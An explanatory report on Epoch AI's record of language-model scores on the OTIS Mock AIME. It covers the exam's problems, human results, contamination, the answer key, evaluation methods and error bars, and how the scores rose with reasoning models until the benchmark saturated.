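# Epoch AI's record of AI scores on the OTIS Mock AIME

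## The OTIS Mock AIME and the problems Epoch AI took from it

Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks progress in artificial intelligence. One of its tests for language models is a set of 45 problems from the OTIS Mock AIME, an unofficial mathematics exam that students write every year in the style of an official American contest. Epoch AI publishes the scores on its Benchmarking Hub, a public database of model results, and plots them against each model's release date.

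The official contest is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which the Mathematical Association of America holds each February. Contestants have three hours for 15 problems, and every answer is an integer from 0 to 999. For strong students it is a step towards the USA Mathematical Olympiad. The format also suits testing AI models, because nobody has to grade a proof and a blind guess has only a one in a thousand chance of being right. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, uses the two 2025 AIME exams as a single 30-problem benchmark that a program can mark by exact match.

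Evan Chen is an olympiad coach who runs a training programme called Olympiad Training for Individual Study (OTIS). In December 2023, Chen released the first OTIS Mock AIME, mainly to let OTIS students try writing problems, according to Chen's blog post *OTIS Mock AIME 2024* (vEnhance, 2023). The exam keeps the AIME's length, time limit and answer format, but on its home page, *The OTIS Mock AIME*, Chen promises "significant artistic license" and problems that assume the background of the International Mathematical Olympiad.

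Epoch AI (2024) launched the Benchmarking Hub on 27 November 2024, saying that people in the field often had only AI companies' own claims to rely on. It opened with two tests, GPQA Diamond (PhD-level multiple-choice science questions) and MATH Level 5 (the hardest part of a dataset of high-school competition problems). Two months earlier, OpenAI had released its o1 models, the first public reasoning models. Reasoning models are language models trained to work through a long chain of steps before they answer, and they did far better at competition mathematics than their predecessors.

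Epoch AI says in the Hub's FAQ that it added the mock AIME because it is harder than MATH Level 5, which was by then close to saturation, the point at which top scores are too near the maximum to separate the best models. Epoch AI's *OTIS Mock AIME 2024-2025*, the page that describes the set, places the problems between MATH Level 5 and FrontierMath in difficulty. FrontierMath is a collection of extremely difficult problems that Epoch AI built with outside mathematicians, including Chen. An obscure exam's problems are also less likely to be in models' training data, though Epoch AI does not give that as a reason.

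### The 45 problems

Each mock exam is named for the year of the AIME that follows it, so the "2024" exam appeared on 22 December 2023 and the "2025" exams on 19 December 2024. Epoch AI took all 15 problems from the 2024 exam and all 30 from the two 2025 exams, I and II. Three of the 45 problems come with a figure.

Chen chose the 2024 problems from about 60 proposals, and the popular proposals tended to be hard, with a lot of geometry. Chen (2024) estimates in *OTIS Mock AIME 2024 Report* that the exam was "perhaps 2.5 problems or so harder" than an average AIME, so a student who would normally solve nine problems should expect to solve six or seven. Several editors also found the exam too clean because most problems required one or two ideas and little calculation afterwards, while the official AIME requires more laborious calculation. Mock problems therefore test insight somewhat more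 and stamina somewhat less than official ones.

For 2025, Chen had enough material for two exams and gave them different aims. According to *OTIS Mock AIME 2025 & USEMO 2024 results* (vEnhance, 2024), Exam I would be harder than the AIME by two to four problems and would stretch the idea of what an AIME problem is. Exam II would stay closer to the AIME in difficulty and style, with the olympiad-style problems placed late. So about two thirds of Epoch AI's set is deliberately harder than the AIME, and a model's score on it is not equivalent to an AIME score.

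Problem 6 of exam I gives an idea of the difficulty. There are 2025 green pencils on a table. Every minute, someone removes two pencils at random and adds one pink pencil. After 2023 minutes, two pencils remain. What is the probability that at least one is green?

The solution in Chen (2025), in *OTIS Mock AIME 2025 Report*, starts from a single green pencil. Two of the 2025 pencils go in the first minute, so this one survives with probability 2023/2025. The table then holds 2024 pencils, which makes the chance of surviving the second minute 2022/2024, and so on down to 1/3 in the last minute. Almost everything in the product cancels:

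(2023/2025) × (2022/2024) × (2021/2023) × … × (2/4) × (1/3) = 2/(2025 × 2024) = 1/(2025 × 1012)

The last pencil to arrive is always pink, so at most one green pencil can be left at the end. The chance that one is left is therefore the sum of the green pencils' separate chances, 2025 × 1/(2025 × 1012) = 1/1012. The answer can't be a fraction, so the problem asks for the remainder when the sum of the numerator and denominator, 1013, is divided by 1000. The answer is 13, written 013 on the exam, and 52% of entrants got it right.

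### How people did

Chen publishes score tables after each exam. The means below follow from those tables.

| Exam | Problems public | Report with solutions | Entrants in the table | Mean score (of 15) | Best score | Share solving the easiest and hardest problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 22 Dec 2023 | 20 Jan 2024 | 92 | 6.3 | 15 | 89%, 7% |
| 2025 I | 19 Dec 2024 | 2 Feb 2025 | 82 | 8.0 | 14 | 89%, 5% |
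| 2025 II | 19 Dec 2024 | 2 Feb 2025 | 115 | 8.9 | 13 | 98%, 3% |

The problems vary widely in difficulty, which suits a test that has to measure both weak and strong models. On exam II, 113 of 115 entrants solved problem 3, and four solved problem 14. The three exams include 15 problems that fewer than a quarter of entrants solved. The mean scores on the three exams add up to about 23 of 45, or 52%, but the exams had different entrants, so this is not the average score of a single group.

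The 52% figure should not be read as the human level. Anyone can download the exam and send in answers, and Chen expected a number of students to use it as practice for the official AIME, so the entrants were keen and many were well trained. They also had three hours and no calculator. The choice between exams makes the scores harder still to interpret. Chen meant exam I to be clearly harder than exam II, yet the means differ by less than one problem, perhaps because stronger students preferred the harder exam. The official AIME has a firmer reference point, which the mock exam lacks. *MathArena* (2025), a benchmark that draws on newly released competitions, puts the top 1% of participants in the 2025 AIME at 84.4%.

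Human solve rates are also an unreliable guide to which problems are hard for a machine. In January 2024 Chen reported that ChatGPT 3.5 and Google's Bard had solved none of the 15 problems on the first mock exam. ChatGPT 4 had solved four by writing Python programs, including problem 13, which only 13 of the 92 entrants got right. That problem concerns the integers from 1 to 2024 that meet a certain divisibility condition. A program can test every integer in that range, while a person needs a fair amount of number theory and has to count without making mistakes.

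### Contamination

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test problems or their answers. Epoch AI warns that it may inflate scores on the Hub in general, and is particularly concerned about MATH Level 5. The mock AIME's risk of contamination depends mostly on dates.

The 2025 exams appeared three months after OpenAI released the first o1 models. No model released before 19 December 2024 can have trained on those 30 problems, so the earliest reasoning models could not have recalled the answers. They may have trained on the 15 problems from the 2024 exam, because the solutions had been on the web since January 2024 and a YouTube livestream went through every one.

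There is no guarantee that later models haven't seen the problems in training. Chen's full solutions to the 2025 exams date from 2 February 2025, more than a year before nearly every leading model of late 2026 came out. The forum Art of Problem Solving has threads on all the problems, and anyone can download the 45 as a single dataset from Hugging Face, a site where people share models and data. Epoch AI sensibly uses a CAPTCHA to keep bots away from its own transcripts, but this doesn't block access to the other sources.

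The best evidence on whether exposure of this kind changes scores much comes from the official AIME. *MathArena* plotted each model's score on the 2024 AIME, whose problems and answers were widely available online, against its score on the 2025 AIME, which was new. Because one year's exam can be easier than another's, the plot includes a line for human contestants, which matches the score at each rank in one year with the score at the same rank in the other. A model that had not seen the problems before should land near this line. Most models landed 10 to 20 points above it, meaning they did better on the 2024 exam than their 2025 scores would predict. QwQ-Preview-32B landed nearly 60 points above.

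The gap of 10 to 20 points is weaker evidence than it looks. With only 30 problems a year, chance alone can easily move a middling score by about nine points. All the models also faced the same problems, so a set that happened to suit language models would have raised all their scores together. Chance does not explain a gap of 60 points, though. The team also ran the comparison on the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), another contest with 30 short-answer problems, and found a much smaller gap. They attribute this to HMMT being less prominent and so appearing less often in training data.

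If that is right, it is good news for the mock AIME, which is even more obscure. Developers also have less reason to tune a model against it. *MathArena* counts such tuning as contamination, including the use of benchmark scores to choose between versions of a model. But when the *MathArena* team searched the web for the 30 AIME problems of 2025, it found eight, mostly easier ones, already online in similar form. The same could well be true of student-written problems.

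Epoch AI's problems became public in two batches a year apart, which allows a more direct check for the effect of memorised answers. A model whose training data stop in the middle of 2024 could have seen the 2024 exam with its solutions, but not the 2025 exams. A model with data only up to November 2023 could have seen neither, and one with data from the spring of 2025 could have seen all 45 problems. For each model, one would subtract accuracy on the 2025 problems from accuracy on the 2024 problems. If memorisation has no effect, models of similar overall strength should show a similar difference whatever their cutoff. If memorisation raises scores, the difference should rise for models with data from 2024 and fall back for models with later data.

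The human results can be used to estimate how much a model's scores should differ between the two years. Entrants averaged about two problems fewer on the 2024 exam than on the 2025 exams, or 14 percentage points, so equal scores from a model would be a little suspicious. This assumes that the entrants were equally good in both years and that the same problems are hard for models and people, and neither assumption is safe. Fifteen problems is also a small sample, with each worth almost seven percentage points, and the method stops working once models get nearly everything right in both years.

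Epoch AI's description of the set does not break down scores by exam year, but an outsider could calculate the breakdown because the public log viewer on the Hub shows how the scorer judged each answer. Until someone does, it is reasonable to assume that scores from before 2025 are nearly free of memorization and that later scores may reflect some, though probably less than scores on the official 2024 AIME.

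### The answer key

With 45 problems, a single wrong entry in the answer key would limit a perfect model to 97.8%. An error of that size hardly matters while models score 50%, but it becomes important when the best ones are separated by a problem or two. Epoch AI has begun to audit benchmarks for such faults through Benchmark Reviews, an initiative announced in *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026) that classifies each benchmark as verified, flawed or lacking enough information.

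The exam results are a fair test of the mock AIME's answer key. Each of the 45 problems, including the hardest, had at least four entrants who reached the official answer, and four people are very unlikely to guess the same number out of a thousand. Chen also prints a worked solution to each problem. The solution to problem 10 of exam I has a 54 that should be a 64, but its total of 224 is correct.

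Agreement among entrants is limited evidence that a problem and its answer are correct. Entrants can share a mistake, as on problem 13 of the 2024 exam, where Chen saw several students make the same counting error. They can also agree on the answer to an impossible problem. Problem 13 of the 2026 exam, which is not part of Epoch AI's set, described a quadrilateral with a perimeter of 3000 that cannot exist, yet most contestants reached the same answer, according to *OTIS Mock AIME 2026 Report* (Chen, 2026). Chen changed the perimeter to 2048 within days and accepted both answers. The reports on the 2024 and 2025 exams have no errata section.

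## How Epoch AI runs the test, and why labs' AIME scores differ

### From prompt to mark

In a run, a model works through all 45 problems once. For each one, such as the pencil problem, whose official answer is 013, Epoch AI sends the model a message that opens with "Please solve this AIME problem step by step" and gives the range of possible answers. The problem follows, with instructions to show the work and end with the word ANSWER, a colon and a number. The message includes no worked examples.

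Developers can also put standing instructions, called a system prompt, before a user's message. Epoch AI leaves the system prompt empty for every model. It uses the models through their APIs, the interfaces companies offer to other people's software, and keeps each API's default temperature. Temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each next word. Because of this chance, a model can solve the pencil problem in one run and get it wrong in the next.

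Some models don't accept images, so for the three problems with a figure, Epoch AI instead sends every model the code that draws it, written in TikZ or Asymptote, two languages for technical drawing. This treats the models equally but makes the test slightly different from the one students take. Problem 14 of the 2024 exam, for example, is about a cardboard triangle that someone cuts up, partly flips over and reassembles. Students can look at a drawing of the result, which models have to reconstruct from code.

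A second language model checks whether the first model's final answer matches the integer in the key. A model that ends with "so the remainder is 13" instead of using the requested format can still get the point. By contrast, UK AISI's *AIME 2025*, a public version of the official exam for testing models, uses exact matching.

Lenient marking mostly helps weak models. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, Epoch AI gives no credit for badly formatted answers, and Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% over 16 runs, below the 25% expected from random guessing. The marking model could make mistakes, but comparing two integers is a very easy marking task.

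### The code and the logs

Epoch AI runs the test with Inspect, an open-source library from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). A test in Inspect is called a "task" and combines a set of questions, a procedure for the model and a scoring method. The procedure can be a single call to the model or a long session in which the model uses tools. Epoch AI wrote its own task for the mock AIME, but adapted other people's tasks for GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5.

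Epoch AI publishes the task code, but when it rebuilt its testing system in February 2025, it warned in *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025) that the public copies might differ slightly from the code used to produce the scores. It keeps internal links from each run to the exact version of the code, and has said it plans to make them public.

The log viewer is the better record, and Epoch AI recommends it as the best way to understand the settings. After passing a CAPTCHA, a visitor can see the prompt for each problem, the model's full response, the mark and the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Epoch AI shares less from some other tests on the Hub. It has withheld the MATH Level 5 logs because of copyright discussions, and for FrontierMath it shows only the model's work on ten public questions.

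The written description of the mock AIME doesn't cover tool use, token limits or reasoning effort. The closest public evidence is the code for GPQA Diamond, a version of which tadamcz posted on GitHub as *Epoch AI GPQA implementation (based on inspect_evals)*. That version sends each question in one prompt, repeats the test 16 times, gives the model no tools and sets no token limit or effort level. The mock AIME probably works the same way, especially since Epoch AI objects to the use of Python on exams of this kind. But Epoch AI wrote the mock AIME task separately, so its settings may differ.

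A token limit can lower a model's score, because a model that runs out of tokens may never reach an answer. In 2025, Epoch AI limited models to 100,000 tokens on FrontierMath. It found that more and more models were hitting that limit, and planned to rerun several of them with a higher limit.

Reasoning effort is the setting that controls how long a reasoning model works before it answers. Some of Epoch AI's entries indicate it. One model is listed as "glm-5.2_max", and Epoch AI's *Grok-3 mini* page mentions high reasoning effort. AI World's *GPT-5 leads in key math reasoning benchmarks* (2025) reports that in August 2025 the Hub had separate medium and high entries for GPT-5, and that the medium one led the mock AIME with 87.2%. Epoch AI's *GPT-5* page now gives 91% but doesn't state the effort.

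### What the error bars mean

Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on the mock AIME and reports the average. On its chart, error bars extend one standard error above and below each point. The standard error is the expected size of the random error in a measured average. Epoch AI calculates it using the method in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a statistics paper from the AI company Anthropic.

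Miller treats the problems in a test as a random draw from a vast imaginary pool of similar problems. What one wants to know is how the model would do on the whole pool. Luck can distort the estimate in two ways: the draw may happen to suit the model, and the model may have a good or bad day on the problems it gets. For a test of n problems and K runs, the standard error is

√((V + W/K) / n)

V measures how much the model's chance of success varies from problem to problem. W is the average variance of a single attempt at a problem, and it is zero if, for each problem, the model always succeeds or always fails.

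A hypothetical model that always solves 36 of the 45 problems and solves each of the other nine half the time has an expected accuracy of (36 + 4.5)/45, or 90%. Its chance of success is 1 on 80% of the problems and 0.5 on the rest, so V = 0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.4² = 0.04. A single attempt at one of the nine uncertain problems has a variance of 0.25, so W = 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05.

| Runs | Calculation | Standard error |
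|---|---|---|
| 1 | √((0.04 + 0.05) / 45) | 4.5 points |
| 16 | √((0.04 + 0.05/16) / 45) | 3.1 points |
| Unlimited | √(0.04 / 45) | 3.0 points |

Sixteen runs remove nearly all the error caused by chance variation in a model's answers to the same problem, so a thousand more would barely reduce the error further. The remaining error comes from having only 45 problems. Epoch AI would need about 180 problems to halve it.

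Running the models at a temperature of zero would also make repeated answers more alike, but Miller advises against changing the temperature for this purpose. The model may then always solve a problem that it used to solve 60% of the time, and never solve one that it used to solve 40% of the time. The score would still depend on chance, through which problems are in the test, and further runs can't average that out.

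The error bars are narrower than many readers will assume. For the invented model, the bar runs from about 87% to 93%, and an interval of that width should contain the true value only about two thirds of the time. The usual 95% interval is nearly twice as wide, from about 84% to 96%. The method also breaks down for perfect scores. A model that solved every problem in every run would have a standard error of zero, even though it could still fail on a problem outside these 45.

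Two models may still differ in ability when their error bars overlap. All the models face the same problems, so some of the chance variation in their scores is shared. Miller therefore recommends subtracting one model's score from the other's on each problem and calculating the standard error from those differences. If two models each have a standard error of 3.1 points, treating their results as unrelated gives a standard error of 4.4 points for the difference between them. If their scores on individual problems have a correlation of 0.5, the correct figure is 3.1. The chart doesn't show this figure, but anyone with the logs can calculate it.

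### One answer or a thousand

The AIME scores in company announcements come from the official exam, which is easier than most of the mock set and more likely to have been in the training data. A company's score can also differ from Epoch AI's because of how the company ran the test.

OpenAI published three different scores for o1 on the same exam when it announced the model in September 2024. In OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 averaged 74% on the 2024 AIME with one answer per problem. The score rose to 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers to each problem, and to 93% when it generated 1,000 answers per problem and used a separately trained scoring function to choose among them.

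Epoch AI asks each question 16 times, marks each answer separately and averages the marks, so its score estimates how often a single answer is right. The 64-answer vote marks only the most common answer, which can turn an unreliable model into a reliable one. The invented model above gets nine problems right half the time. If its wrong answers are scattered over many different numbers, the right one will nearly always win a vote of 64, and the model will score close to 100%, against 90% by Epoch AI's method. Voting doesn't help when the model keeps making the same mistake, which may be why o1 gained only nine points from it.

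Both methods are legitimate ways to use a model, and OpenAI labelled its figures clearly. But the comparison is misleading if someone copies the highest number into a table of single-answer scores. Google explained in the notes to its Gemini 2.5 Pro results that where it showed two numbers for a Grok model, the higher one came from a majority vote of 64 answers. Some products now do something similar internally. Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of xAI's Grok 4, runs several agents on a problem in parallel and compares their results before it answers.

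Outsiders can't always test the model in a lab's announcement. The o1 that scored 74% was not yet available in September 2024, when OpenAI released an early version, o1-preview, which scored 44.6% with a single answer. Epoch AI only reports models that it can run itself, so anyone comparing its results with a launch announcement should check that the model names match exactly.

Companies also tend to report scores from their models' highest computation settings. Unless it stated otherwise, OpenAI ran o1 at the maximum setting for computation per answer, and its charts show o1's accuracy on the AIME rising with that computation. An independent test at a lower setting should therefore give a lower score, even if both tests were run correctly.

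Averaging more runs makes a score steadier but doesn't tend to raise or lower it. *AIME 2025*, the public Inspect version of the exam, lists GPT-4.1 nano at 26.7%, or 8 of the 30 problems, with a standard error of 8.2 points. Lemmata's *AI did well on the 2025 AIME* (2025) notes that *MathArena* asks each model each question four times. This makes the result considerably steadier. Publishing only the best of several runs would inflate a company's score, but nothing in these announcements suggests that OpenAI or xAI did so.

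Small differences in settings can matter even when the questions are identical. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI got 55%, give or take 3 points, over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributes the gap to settings but can't say which ones, because companies often don't publish their prompt or temperature. OpenAI's post on o1 has a similar unexplained discrepancy, giving GPT-4o's accuracy on the 2024 AIME as 12% in the text and 9.3% for single answers in the appendix.

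### The dispute over Python

Tools have caused the sharpest disagreement. xAI's launch announcement, *Grok 4* (9 July 2025), presented a model trained to use a code interpreter and web search, and its charts included the 2025 AIME. xAI reported a higher AIME score when Grok 4 could run Python. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* called some of the launch charts misleading, partly for this reason. Epoch AI argues that the AIME's problem writers design problems for people to solve by hand and don't try to keep them hard for someone with a computer.

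Problem 15 of the 2025 AIME, for example, asks how many ordered triples of positive integers, each no larger than 3⁶ = 729, have cubes that add up to a multiple of 3⁷ = 2187. Solving it by hand takes some number theory and a long case-by-case calculation. Solving it with a program takes a few lines of code and very little computing time. The program can divide each of the 729 cubes by 2187 and count how often each remainder occurs. It then goes through the roughly 531,000 pairs of first and second numbers and looks up how many third numbers complete each pair. When Epoch AI gave Grok 4 the problem 100 times through the API, the model got it right twice.

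OpenAI is more relaxed about tools, but its *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) also warns readers not to compare AIME results with tools directly to those of models without them. It presents the results with tools as examples of how well GPT-5 uses tools. That skill is worth measuring, since people who use these models for real work often let them run code. But the AIME measures it poorly, because a short script removes most of the difficulty from some problems and does little for others. The mock AIME has the same weakness, as ChatGPT 4's programs showed on the first exam.

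### Two models side by side

OpenAI and xAI have published AIME 2025 scores without tools for GPT-5 and Grok 4, so tool use, at least, does not explain any difference from Epoch AI's scores. OpenAI tested GPT-5 at high reasoning effort. The Grok 4 score comes from a table of single-answer scores that xAI published when it released a smaller model, Grok 4 Fast.

| Model | AIME 2025, from the developer | OTIS Mock AIME, from Epoch AI | Gap |
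|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.6% | 91% | about 4 points |
| Grok 4 | 91.7% | 84% | about 8 points |

The last column doesn't measure exaggeration, because the mock set is harder and even an honest developer should expect a gap in this direction. Grok 4's gap amounts to three or four problems out of 45, and chance could account for much of it. If each score came from one run, the standard error of the gap would be about 7 points, because one exam has only 30 problems and the other 45. Repeated runs would only partly reduce that error.

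To check a developer's claim, someone independent has to run the same model on the same exam. *MathArena* did this for Grok 4, and Epoch AI found xAI's results on the AIME and on HMMT, the Harvard-MIT contest, statistically indistinguishable from *MathArena*'s. This is much better evidence than the gap in the table, because luck in the choice of problems affects both results equally. It does not rule out a discrepancy of a point or two, and it covers only one company's model. xAI also paid for the evaluation in which Epoch AI reported the finding, although Epoch AI kept editorial control and criticised xAI's charts in it.

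## How scores rose before and after reasoning models

### Reading the chart

Epoch AI's chart plots each model by its release date, not the date it was tested. GPT-4o appears at 13 May 2024, seven months before Chen published 30 of the 45 problems. Epoch AI added the set to the Hub only after rebuilding its testing system in February 2025, so it added every point for a model from 2023 or 2024 after that.

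This does little harm to the comparison. A dated version of a model does not change after its release, so GPT-4o could not have learned the answers in the meantime. Running old and new models with the same prompt also gives a more consistent series than collecting scores from announcements would. But nobody could have seen this flat curve in the summer of 2024. The choice of models also isn't neutral, because Epoch AI gives priority to leading releases from the main companies.

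The scores below come from the Hub's pages on individual models, each of which compares one model with three others: Epoch AI's *GPT-4o (May 2024)*, *o1-preview*, *o1-mini*, *o1*, *DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025)*, *o3*, *o4-mini* and *GPT-5.1*, along with the GPT-5 page. The pages give rounded scores without standard errors or effort settings, but the score is enough to calculate a maximum standard error. In Miller's formula, V and W add up to p(1 − p) for a model with accuracy p, so the standard error can't exceed about √(p(1 − p)/45), regardless of the number of runs. The last column gives this maximum. With 16 runs, the actual standard error will be somewhat lower.

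| Model | Released | Reasoning model | Accuracy | Standard error, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 9 Apr 2024 | No | 7% | 3.8 points |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | No | 6% | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 Jun 2024 | No | 7% | 3.8 |
| o1-preview | 12 Sep 2024 | Yes | 31% | 6.9 |
| o1-mini | 12 Sep 2024 | Yes | 47% | 7.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 24 Sep 2024 | No | 23% | 6.3 |
| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | Yes | 73% | 6.6 |
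| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 Jan 2025 | Yes | 53% | 7.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 Feb 2025 | Optional | 58% | 7.4 |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | Yes | 84% | 5.5 |
| o4-mini | 16 Apr 2025 | Yes | 82% | 5.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 Jun 2025 | Yes | 84% | 5.5 |
| Grok 4 | 9 Jul 2025 | Yes | 84% | 5.5 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | Yes | 91% | 4.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | Optional | 78% | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 Nov 2025 | Yes | 89% | 4.7 |

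"Optional" marks models that can answer with or without a long chain of reasoning, and the pages don't show which mode Epoch AI used. There is no score for o3-mini, although Epoch AI uses that model's log as the example on the problem set's page, and there is no score for any named model from 2026.

### Near the floor until September 2024

Before reasoning models, every model in the record scored between 4% and 10%, or roughly two to four problems out of 45. Meta's Llama 3, from April 2024, was at the bottom of that range, and its Llama 3.1, from July, was at the top. The differences among these models are too small to rank them.

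The models were still getting better at mathematics, but the mock AIME was too hard to show it. On MATH Level 5, Llama 3 scored 23% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released two months later, scored 52%. On the mock AIME, they scored 4% and 7%.

The version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that Google released twelve days after OpenAI's first reasoning models was not a reasoning model, but it scored 23%. An updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released the following month, scored 8%. Gemini 1.5 Pro's result is probably not a fluke, because it also beat that model on MATH Level 5, by 70% to 57%. Some of the rise in scores was evidently possible without long reasoning. It isn't clear that o1-preview was better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, because it scored only 8 points higher and the standard error of that gap could be as large as 9 points.

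### From 6% to 73% in seven months

This doubt does not apply to the rise as a whole. GPT-4o solved about three of the 45 problems on average, and o1, released seven months later, solved about 33. The difference of 67 percentage points is about nine times its largest possible standard error.

Memorised answers can't explain o1's overall score of 73%. Even if o1 had memorised all 15 answers from the 2024 exam, it would still have needed to solve about 18 of the 30 newer problems, or 60%.

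The improvement was uneven across subjects at first. Epoch AI reports that o1-preview scored 50% on GPQA Diamond, a science test, and GPT-4o scored 49%, while o1-preview led by 25 points on the mock AIME. The smaller o1-mini did better than o1-preview on both tests. The full o1 later improved the science score too, reaching 77%.

Other developers followed within weeks. DeepSeek-R1, whose weights anyone can download, reached 53% in January 2025, and an updated version reached 66% in May. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 58%. All three scores are clearly higher than any from the first half of 2024, but the gap between the January version of R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet is too small to show which is better. Both were probably worse than o1, which scored 20 points above R1 and 15 above Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

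### Small steps near the top

From April 2025 the leading scores are close together. Four models from three companies scored between 82% and 84%, a range worth less than one problem. Even the 11-point gain from o1 to o3 is only slightly larger than its maximum standard error of 8.6 points. A problem-by-problem comparison of the logs might well confirm that o3 was better, as its record on other tests suggests, but the two averages aren't enough to establish it.

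GPT-5 then reached 91%, seven points above o3, with a standard error of up to 6.9. GPT-5.1 scored two points lower, which is not evidence of a decline. Over the same three months, OpenAI's score on ARC-AGI-2, a visual puzzle test, rose from 10% to 18%. The mock AIME again failed to register the change, this time because scores were already near the maximum.

GPT-5's score has apparently changed by more than the gap between those two models, from the 87.2% that AI World reported in August 2025 to the 91% that Epoch AI now gives. A rerun or a different setting could explain the change. AI World isn't reliable on the details, since it ranks the medium-effort version first in one paragraph and fourth in the next. It also reported 86.6% for high effort, but the difference from medium is about a quarter of one problem, which is too small to suggest that more effort hurt the model.

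Newer models don't always score higher. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 78% in September 2025, below models released five months earlier. This is consistent with a May 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's collection *AI in math*, which found that Anthropic's Claude models had tended to do worse at mathematics, and better at software engineering, than their general level would suggest.

### How the models were solving the problems

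In a mid-2025 study of Grok 4 funded by xAI, Epoch AI combined results from three sets of problems: 30 from the 2025 AIME, 30 from the February 2025 HMMT and the 45 from the mock AIME. The previous best composite score was 85%, shared by Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini at high effort. Grok 4 scored 88%, which Epoch AI called a small step forward.

Even that may overstate the gain, because three points on 105 problems is about three problems, well within the range of chance. The mock AIME also seems to have contributed very little to the gain, since Grok 4 scored 84% on it, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro and two points above o4-mini.

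The study reviewed dozens of solutions from several leading models and concluded that they consistently "grind it out", turning a problem into equations and working through the algebra, where a strong human contestant looks for a shortcut. Grok 4's advantage was that it could get through longer calculations with fewer mistakes.

Problem 9 of the 2025 AIME shows the difference. The parabola y = x² − 4 is rotated by 60° about the origin, and the task is to find where the two curves meet in the lower right quarter of the plane. The models found the equation of the rotated parabola, substituted y = x² − 4 into it and solved the resulting equation of degree four. A person may notice that, because the parabola is symmetrical, rotating it has the same effect as reflecting it in the line y = −√3x. The curves therefore meet where the original parabola crosses that line, so the person only has to solve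 the quadratic equation x² + √3x − 4 = 0.

Laborious work is an effective way to pass an exam with numerical answers, especially for a model, which doesn't get tired. A model can therefore reach 84% on these problems with little of the inventiveness that the same score would suggest in a student.

### The triangle that no model had solved

Models had solved all but four of the 105 problems in at least one recorded attempt. One of the four was Problem 14 of the 2024 mock exam. In it, three straight cuts of equal length x pass through the centre of a cardboard equilateral triangle and divide it into three identical small triangles and three identical quadrilaterals. When the small triangles are turned over, all six pieces fit together into a new equilateral triangle with a hexagonal hole. The hole's angles are all equal, and its sides are 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2 in order. The task is to find x.

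The pieces cover the same area as before, so the new triangle's area exceeds the old one's by the area of the hole. The hole is an equilateral triangle of side 8 with an equilateral triangle of side 3 missing from each corner, so its area is 8² − 3 × 3² = 37, counted in equilateral triangles of side 1.

The next step is to compare the sides of the two large triangles. The centre divides each cut into a longer part u and a shorter part v, so x = u + v. The ends of the cuts divide each side of the old triangle into lengths p, q and r, where q is the base of a small triangle and p is next to the end of a longer part. After the rearrangement, each outer side consists of u, q and v. Inside, an edge of length u lies against one of length p, and an edge of length r against one of length v. The parts that stick out, u − p and r − v, form the sides of the hole. The new side is longer than the old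 one by

(u + q + v) − (p + q + r) = (u − p) − (r − v) = 3 − 2 = 1

The order has to be 3 − 2 because the new triangle is larger. If the old side is s, then (s + 1)² − s² = 37, which gives s = 18.

The rest is routine. The centre of the old triangle is 3√3 from each side, which is the height of a small triangle with base q and sides u and v that meet at 60°. Writing the small triangle's area in two ways gives uv = 6q, and the law of cosines gives q² = u² + v² − uv = x² − 3uv = x² − 18q. The new side is x + q = 19, so substituting q = 19 − x gives x = 703/56, or about 12.55.

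None of this is deep, but a model that tends to use coordinates has to work out where every corner ends up after the flipping and refitting, which Epoch AI expected to take a very long computation. The models also had only the code for the drawing. Epoch AI still thought the problem was similar in kind to what models were already doing, and predicted that a model would solve it with more scale.

A model has since solved the triangle problem. The Hub's model pages, which don't name the model, now list 100% as the best score on the set, and a model that always failed one problem could get no more than 97.8%. If the top model had the usual 16 runs, a score that rounds to 100% allows at most three wrong answers in 720 attempts, so the model solved the triangle problem at least 13 times out of 16. The score doesn't show how the model found the answer, and Chen's solution had been online since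 January 2024.

The leading models of 2025 probably fell short of a full score in large part because they were unreliable. In an analysis of *MathArena* results by difficulty, Epoch AI found that several models scored above 95% on all but the last two problems of each AIME. GPT-5 averaged 69% on those four hardest problems. It solved each of them at least once in four attempts, but sometimes made mistakes. The mock AIME has more very hard problems than the official exam, so such mistakes would have kept lowering scores on it for longer.

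### A full score, and what Epoch AI did next

The best score is 100%, so the set is saturated, though it can still distinguish a weak model from a strong one. The official AIME is saturated too. The top twelve scores on the now archived *AIME leaderboard* from Vals AI, another company that tests models, range from 95.4% to 98.1%.

Epoch AI seems to have kept running at least some new models on the mock AIME after 2025. No model in the table comes near 100%, so the top score probably belongs to one released after GPT-5.1. It is less clear how regularly Epoch AI runs the test on new models. Its page *GPT-5.2*, on a model OpenAI released in December 2025, has no mock AIME score, though such pages show only a selection of tests. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* still lists the mock AIME among the 59 benchmarks that feed into the Epoch Capabilities Index, its combined scale of model ability, but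 old scores would be enough to keep it there.

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026) describes the familiar benchmark design as text-only tasks with easily marked answers that expert humans can do within several hours, and calls it obsolete. Its main example is GPQA. The mock AIME also fits this design almost exactly, with code in place of its three figures.

The article recommends giving up at least one of the ingredients. One option is to use pictures. Epoch AI's staff laid out the parts of an IKEA product and asked models which step of the manual first used each part, and the best models scored about 40%. Other options are much longer tasks, work that only a human expert can judge, and problems that no human has solved.

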